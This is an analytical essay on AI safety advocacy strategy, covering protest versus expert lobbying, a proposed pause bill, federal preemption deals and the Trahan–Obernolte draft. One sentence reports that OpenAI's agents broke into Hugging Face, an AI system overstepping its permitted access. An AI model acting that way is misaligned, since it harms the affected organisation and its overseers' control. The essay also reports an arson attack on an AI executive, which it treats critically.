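Leicht instead proposed separate groups, each speaking for a narrow constituency on an issue its members already cared about. His model was the youth group Encode, which since its work on SB 1047 had made progress with legislation against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Other groups might speak for artists on copyright or for workers on automation. He expected such groups to be harder to capture, and their mistakes to do less damage to safety organisations, because nobody would see the groups as mainly about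 AI safety.

The message test favours this plan where children are concerned, but Leicht's own objection about money applies to it. A group that presents itself as a voice for artists while safety funders pay for it is closer to astroturfing than a protest against superintelligence whose organisers are open about what they want. Leicht did require that such groups credibly represent their members' convictions, but they would also have to be frank about their donors.

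Leicht's February and September essays are hard to reconcile. In February, he found the movement weak on both public support and trust in its experts. In September, he named authentic public support and expert credibility as AI safety's two strengths. The moratorium vote between the two essays may have changed his mind about the public. His two claims about public opinion can both be true if support is broad but shallow, enough to stop an unpopular bill but too little to pass a new one.

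But if support is that shallow, advocates have a stronger reason to try to deepen it. Leicht replied that events would make AI politically important anyway, so a lack of general public support was unlikely to be what held safety policy back. Public interest did rise in 2026, but organisers were also active by then, and nobody can tell how much of the rise would have happened without them.

### Blame for the radicals

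Leicht feared that protesters would also damage the experts. Few people outside the field know its arguments, so a visible protest could easily become the public's main idea of AI safety. Opponents would then use any blunder by the protesters against the think tanks. He recalled the damage the field had suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor convicted of fraud in 2023.

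Advocates of protest often cite the radical flank effect, in which a cause's extreme wing makes its moderates look reasonable. Leicht accepted that much research supports it, but only where the public can tell the moderates and the radicals apart. He thought the public was very unlikely to do so when the same donors funded both.

Social Change Lab's work on Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads in 2021 to demand home insulation, supports both sides of this argument. The public disliked the tactics, and the group admitted it had not achieved its goals. But the researchers credit it with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which helped more moderate organisations win policy changes. Rogers, who presents this evidence in Transformer, also says the effect can be negative, particularly if people turn to violence. Leicht's condition held in the British case because the moderates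 were separate organisations that pursued the same goal by gentler means.

In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argued that a broad movement would make such attacks less likely because it gives angry people something else to do, and noted that decades of climate activism had not produced comparable violence against oil executives.

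Press coverage of the attack linked safety activism with violence, much as Leicht had feared. But the movement was still tiny at the time. A protest outside AI companies' offices the month before had drawn a couple of hundred people at most. Experts who avoid movement-building can therefore still be associated with violence, though they can distance themselves from the radicals. The Center for AI Safety, for example, parted with Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he called burning down the AI labs the "proper reaction" to their race. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want the labs shut down.

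Some supporters of a popular movement draw a different lesson from SB 1047. They argue that the bill's moderation gained nothing, because the industry fought it as hard as it would have fought a radical bill. On this view, a loud demand for a pause is useful even if it fails, because it makes the next bill like SB 1047 look moderate.

### The argument over a pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned that demand into a bill, which they announced on 25 March 2026. It would ban new AI data centres in the United States until the country had strong safeguards to keep AI safe, share its gains with workers, and protect communities from higher electricity prices and environmental damage. Sanders's office calls the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI".

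A week later, in *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argued that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause. He thought AI was developing under unusually lucky conditions because several private companies shared the lead, democracies controlled most of the supply chain, and a shortage of computing power prevented sudden leaps in capability. A pause could break up this industry, and whoever restarted it might do so under worse conditions.

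Leicht expected the bill to fail. Josh Hawley, a populist Republican senator, had expressed sympathy with its sponsors' concerns, but ideas that unite the populist wings of both parties seldom get 60 votes in the Senate. Moderates could also attack the bill to show that they were reasonable. Within hours, Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected it outright, using terms such as "idiocy" and "China First". Leicht concluded that the radical flank effect could not work here, because no moderate was offering a milder version of the proposal.

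Leicht was more worried about what would happen if some form of pause did pass. He thought safety advocates would be among the weakest members of the coalition behind it, so their partners could drop the export controls or the limits on what companies develop internally when bargaining got difficult. The sponsors would want a victory before the presidential primaries, but an international treaty would take far longer, and one country that stayed out could offer the industry a new home. He therefore expected Congress to pass a national pause and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then regroup abroad, outside the control of democracies, so he considered a national pause worse than none. The Sanders bill does restrict chip exports, but Leicht thought supply chains would move over time and that other countries could pool the chips they already had.

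A critic on LessWrong, a forum where many safety advocates write, rejected the idea that a pause reshuffles the cards, arguing that its purpose is to buy time to solve the safety problem. The critic expected America's security establishment to oppose a one-sided pause, and the president to veto it or seek an international one. The critic also thought it unlikely that safety advocates would have just enough influence to cause trouble but too little to get what they wanted, as Leicht's scenario required. An anti-AI movement was forming regardless of Leicht's views, the critic argued, and safety advocates would do better to join it and influence its direction.

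In his answer, Leicht conceded that he had not properly explained why a pause would amount to a fresh draw. He argued that the investment boom funding AI would probably not survive a pause, but people would still know that advanced AI is possible, and governments or companies might pursue it by methods designed to escape notice. He also agreed that the movement would happen either way, a considerable change from September, when he had hoped to persuade funders not to create one.

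Leicht still did not think safety advocates should join a popular anti-AI movement. The critic was counting on a security establishment strong enough to delay a popular ban for months or years of negotiation, but unwilling or unable to kill it. Leicht found that implausible, especially under Trump. He also said the critic had misunderstood his fear, which was that safety advocates could ruin their own reputation by joining an anti-AI movement even if they were never strong enough to redirect it.

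Leicht has the stronger argument about the security establishment, because the critic's hopes depend on several unreliable actors behaving just as required. But Leicht's own scenario, in which a pause drives the industry abroad, is also less likely than the space he gives it suggests, because by his account a pause has little chance of passing. The harm to safety advocates' reputation doesn't depend on the bill becoming law, and the moderates' reaction is some evidence of that harm. Leicht prefers transparency rules and outside audits to a pause, but he didn't answer the critic's question about what should happen if an audit found that a system was too dangerous.

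The critic had also accused him of assuming that the political climate would not change much. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, an advocate of pausing wrote in the post *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* that a pause or slowdown was "pretty likely". A conversation with another AI researcher had made the same advocate more wary of a pause.

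## What did he propose instead, and what came of it?

A week after declaring the 2023 playbook obsolete, Leicht proposed rebuilding the field with more varied organisations and ideas. He argued in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (24 February 2025) that such a field could take more chances and would be less vulnerable strategically. He returned to this idea in 2026, when the movement expected a great deal of new money. In between, he promoted a more specific proposal, a deal with the movement's opponents.

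### The offer

The deal was about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration after writing his essay on the SB 1047 veto, had drafted such a law. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Be It Enacted* (2025) is a copy of his proposal dated 2 October.

Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have had to disclose how they assess and reduce severe risks. Developers of widely used language models would have had to publish a "model spec", a document describing how they intend a model to behave, with an annex on what they change for children. In return, for three years states could not have enacted AI laws on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health that bind developers. As Ball explained in Hyperdimensional, consumer protection, civil rights and other general laws would still have applied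 to AI, and the disclosure duties would have outlasted the three years.

About a week later, Leicht endorsed the idea in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* but thought Ball was offering too little. Ball's main concession to safety advocates was a national version of SB 53, which they already had in California. Leicht wanted at least some light testing of models before release, or modest rules for the companies that build them. In return, advocates would have to leave current harms, such as those to children and jobs, out of the bill. The federal law would then override state laws on more subjects than it regulated, which would attract the accelerationists, Leicht's word for people who want fast AI development with little regulation.

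He wanted the talks to begin in private, because a safety group that negotiated openly and failed would have annoyed its allies for nothing. He said groups with close allies on the left could voice "mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they weren't fighting the bill. This advice is odd, because he had complained in May that officials see through political opportunism. Unions and child safety groups would probably have learned about the private assurances, since they also talk to congressional offices.

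### Why he was in a hurry

Leicht thought safety advocates were confusing two political contests. They were gaining in the older one, against accelerationists, because the public disliked AI and wanted rules, and people worried about any of its harms could unite against a moratorium on state laws if it offered them nothing in return. But a broader politics of AI was forming around jobs, child safety and dislike of technology companies. He thought both camps would lose influence as voters came to care more about those issues, so advocates could beat the accelerationists and still get no frontier safety law.

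Many advocates hoped to stay in the broad coalition and add useful clauses to its bills. For example, a child safety law might also strengthen the government's AI testing center. Leicht argued that if industry or one wavering lawmaker demanded that clause's removal in exchange for letting the bill pass, the child safety groups would have to risk their own law to save it. He saw little reason to think they would.

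Leading the Future, the accelerationist super-PAC, made this worse. It had started with $100 million, and Leicht expected it to copy Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super-PAC that had frightened many politicians. He imagined its staff phoning congressional offices, mentioning the money and reading out a list of groups to avoid. An office would keep talking to a union, because voters care about jobs, but few voters would notice if it dropped a safety group. The super-PAC might be unable to stop a popular bill but could get the frontier safety clauses removed. Other members of the coalition might then stop inviting safety groups to meetings to avoid the super-PAC's attention. Leicht didn't think rival donations would solve this, since safety donors could defend some candidates but not promise to protect everybody.

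Some advocates wanted to wait for the November 2026 midterms, which might bring in sympathetic Democrats. Leicht answered that a partisan bill would probably fail in the Senate anyway. The new Congress would not meet until January 2027, a long wait given how fast AI is developing, and by then candidates would have learned to campaign against AI.

If unions and child safety groups are powerful enough to push safety advocates to the margins, they may also be powerful enough to block a deal that overrides the state laws they want. Leicht only partly dealt with this difficulty. He suggested winning over a lawmaker or two with a provision they favoured and moving child safety into separate federal bills. He also thought that even a failed attempt at a deal would reopen contacts between the two camps and might spare them an expensive fight.

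### The talks fail

Some of those contacts existed already. In *A Coalition For The Future*, a guest essay from the same autumn, Leicht described The Curve, a Berkeley conference where much of the private conversation was about this "grand bargain". Few of the people he spoke to there would have refused it if it had been up to them. But many had been on opposite sides over SB 1047, and they suspected each other of planning to cheat. In the following weeks, a public call to prohibit superintelligence alarmed the movement's critics, and accelerationists attacked Anthropic and SB 53 on social media.

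By late November the two sides were preparing to fight. President Trump had declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*), and a draft executive order against state AI laws had leaked. In *The Night Before Preemption*, Leicht read the draft as a way to push Congress to legislate. Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for preemption, and safety donors were reportedly forming their own super-PAC. Leicht thought Leading the Future had made compromise much harder by targeting a moderate like Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author. He still advised advocates to consider accepting even a victory with serious drawbacks if the alternative was postponement.

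They got neither. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, supporters of a ban on state AI laws tried to pass it in the annual defence bill after the moratorium failed in July. That attempt also failed, and Trump issued his order in December.

In April 2026, *Seductive Salience* set out a more general theory of why Leicht distrusted public attention. Salience is how much voters care about an issue compared with others. When it is high, politicians can pass large measures, such as redistribution to workers who lose their jobs, but the details depend on the public mood and on what else is in the news. That is tolerable where any step in roughly the right direction helps. Leicht thought frontier safety was different, because a clumsy rule could do more harm than none, for example by encouraging companies to keep their best models to themselves. He admitted that delaying the public's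 say was troubling, but argued that elected representatives are entitled to try to solve a problem during their term, after which voters can judge them on the result. His argument is less convincing because he also suggested that both camps use political money to discourage politicians from raising the issue, which would make it harder for voters to judge their representatives' record on it.

### The Trahan and Obernolte draft

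On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act that was close to Leicht's deal. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), two more members from each party joined in releasing the 269-page draft.

Its main safety duties would fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have to publish plans for dealing with catastrophic risks, including risks from models they use only internally, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) adds that they would have to follow those plans, report safety incidents and submit to outside audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and the power to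 license the auditors and write rules for them.

In exchange, the draft would suspend state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Laws on how people use or deploy AI would remain. The federal version would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could help enforce it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation announced advertisements in Trahan's home state on the Monday of that week, three days before the draft appeared (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). The group's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that the bill would turn existing state laws from a minimum into a maximum, although Congress had been much slower than the states to regulate technology.

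The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but also rejected the preemption. More than 200 state lawmakers opposed the preemption too, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI*. The teachers' union AFT and the public employees' union AFSCME signed a letter, published by Check My Ads, asking for a strong federal minimum that states could build on. Encode, the youth group that Leicht had held up as a model in September, also belonged to the coalition.

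Leicht liked the draft. In July, in *The Flood*, he complained that the Massachusetts advertisements ignored the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He thought safety groups had bet that better terms would come if they waited, and that they should keep the alliance that had beaten the moratorium. He did not call either bet unreasonable, and he conceded that the bill would probably have failed anyway. But he worried that a politician who cares about frontier safety but disagrees with the coalition on copyright, privacy or jobs might now expect to be punished for proposing a compromise.

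The advertisements give some support to his theory of the marginal member. Americans for Responsible Innovation led the campaign, so it was hardly marginal organisationally. But it campaigned on children and civil rights, and the advertisements did not mention the risks that safety advocates care about most.

### Did waiting help?

The safety groups' first bet looks better than Leicht's October essay suggests. The 2026 draft would require much more of developers than Ball's proposal from eight months earlier.

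| | Ball's proposal, October 2025 | Trahan and Obernolte's draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Developers disclose them | Developers publish and follow them, and the Commerce Department can set minimum standards |
| Outside audits | None | Required, by federally licensed auditors |
| Documents on particular models | Model specs for widely used language models | Model cards with the results of safety evaluations |
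| State laws affected | New AI laws that bind developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health | Existing and new laws that specifically regulate AI development |
| Length of preemption | Three years | Three years |

The comparison exaggerates the change because Ball's text was one writer's opening offer. Obernolte's record is better evidence, since he supported the moratorium in the summer of 2025 and endorsed audits and federal rulemaking a year later. The draft also arguably meets the minimum Leicht had set in October, because its duties apply to companies and include outside checks on their safety practices.

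It is less clear that the coalition deserves the credit. Bullock (2026) reports in *Congress Should Do Something* that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democratic partner, so Democrats' refusal to accept preemption without concessions probably increased what he had to offer. But Trahan said she decided to support a bill because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April. Leicht had written in October that warning shots would not be enough to help frontier policy. The Mythos announcement was such a warning shot, and it seems to have led to the most serious federal draft so far, though not to a law.

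Bullock, who works on catastrophic AI risk at the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most careful case against the draft. He calls it the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but thinks enacting it unchanged would do more harm than good. His main objection is to the phrase "specifically regulating", which courts might apply to a state law's effect as well as its wording. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively imposed a rule on slaughterhouses that federal law barred states from imposing. By the same logic, courts could strike down a state rule for companies that offer chatbots to children if the companies could obey it only by retraining the model.

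He cares even more about the laws that states have not yet written. He expects the risks to grow, and states to pass laws in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026. Because federal laws are much harder to pass than state laws, a decent framework from 2026 could remain in place long after it had become inadequate. He also thinks it makes no political sense to override child safety laws in exchange for a bill with no child safety provisions. This is an objection to a central part of Leicht's formula, the requirement that preemption be broader than the new federal rules.

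Bullock would accept a narrower deal in which federal audit, transparency and reporting rules replace only the state laws on those subjects. He believes most of the safety community would then support the bill or stay neutral. He also shares some of Leicht's impatience with people who rejected the draft outright. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw a model, though no procedure had been designed for such a case. Bullock expects more improvisation like this until Congress acts.

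Salib (2025) made an earlier argument for relying on the states in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. He defended New York's RAISE Act, then awaiting the governor's signature, against critics who preferred a federal law. Salib thought most AI bills were badly written and that a random one from Congress would probably be worse than the RAISE Act. He also expected no federal action on AI safety for years, and advised people worried about catastrophe to accept the good state bill available.

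The 2026 draft shows that Congress can produce a better text than Salib feared. Bullock thinks its audits would work better than those in Illinois, where companies choose and pay their auditors and no agency has explicit power to set detailed standards. He also points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, satisfies California's law with a cursory, general safety framework, which federal minimum standards could prevent. But Salib's practical advice still holds. The state laws already exist, while the draft came from two fairly junior members without evident support from their parties' leaders. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) also described the White House as sceptical of strict requirements.

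The safety groups also bet on a broad coalition, which has a good record of blocking legislation it opposes. It is uncertain how much credit the coalition deserves, though, because the Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, attributes the moratorium's defeat to drafting flaws and procedural problems. Leicht's doubts were always about whether the coalition could pass a federal frontier safety law, and it has not yet done so.

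### The New York primary

The super-PAC fight Leicht had hoped to prevent took place in New York's 12th congressional district, where Bores was seeking the Democratic nomination. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him, while Public First, a network of political committees connected to Americans for Responsible Innovation, supported him. Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start, won. In *The Flood*, Leicht put the spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million and said nobody had a convincing account of what it had achieved beyond making Bores better known and drawing attention to the industry's election spending.

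A single primary with a strong favourite can't show much about whether money sways elections. Leicht was more interested in how it affected other politicians. He reported that congressional leaders were encouraging members to take no position on AI, since any race that attracted AI money became a race about AI. That resembles the chill he had predicted in October, except that it affected the whole subject as well as the safety groups. The chill was not complete, since by September McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate AI development.

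Leicht proposed having many separate groups, the idea he had started with in February 2025. Some would be able to talk to Republican security hawks, others to pro-technology moderates or the populist left, and he accepted that they would sometimes fight each other. Employees of the leading AI companies were about to become rich as their firms went public, and many would want to spend money on safety policy. If all that money went through a few organisations with similar politics, opponents could easily identify and attack them. He told donors who favoured a pause to fund groups that campaign for one, although he had argued against a pause in March.

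This would help with one problem he had identified, that some politicians like frontier safety but not the coalition around it, but it would do less to reduce suspicion of the movement's money. In September 2025 he had warned that opponents would trace activists back to their donors, and more organisations would give them more to trace. Leicht thought that if safety money reached every political camp, no camp would have a reason to lead a backlash. But Leading the Future's attack on Bores had let him present himself as a defender of citizens against big technology companies. Candidates can therefore gain from attacking AI money, and voters may not care whether it comes from safety donors or the industry.

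### After the midterms

No deal passed before the elections. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the vote was a weak one on electricity costs. Democrats then won control of both chambers from January 2027. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue for now but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard and tougher oversight (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026).

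Advocates who waited will therefore have a friendlier Congress than the one Leicht wanted them to bargain with, but the same president. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an appetite for heavy regulation among the new members but notes that any bill must survive a veto from an administration that prefers a light touch. Londono hopes this will lead to modest rules. The threat of a veto also means that Democrats will probably have to trade something for Trump's signature, and he has been asking for preemption.
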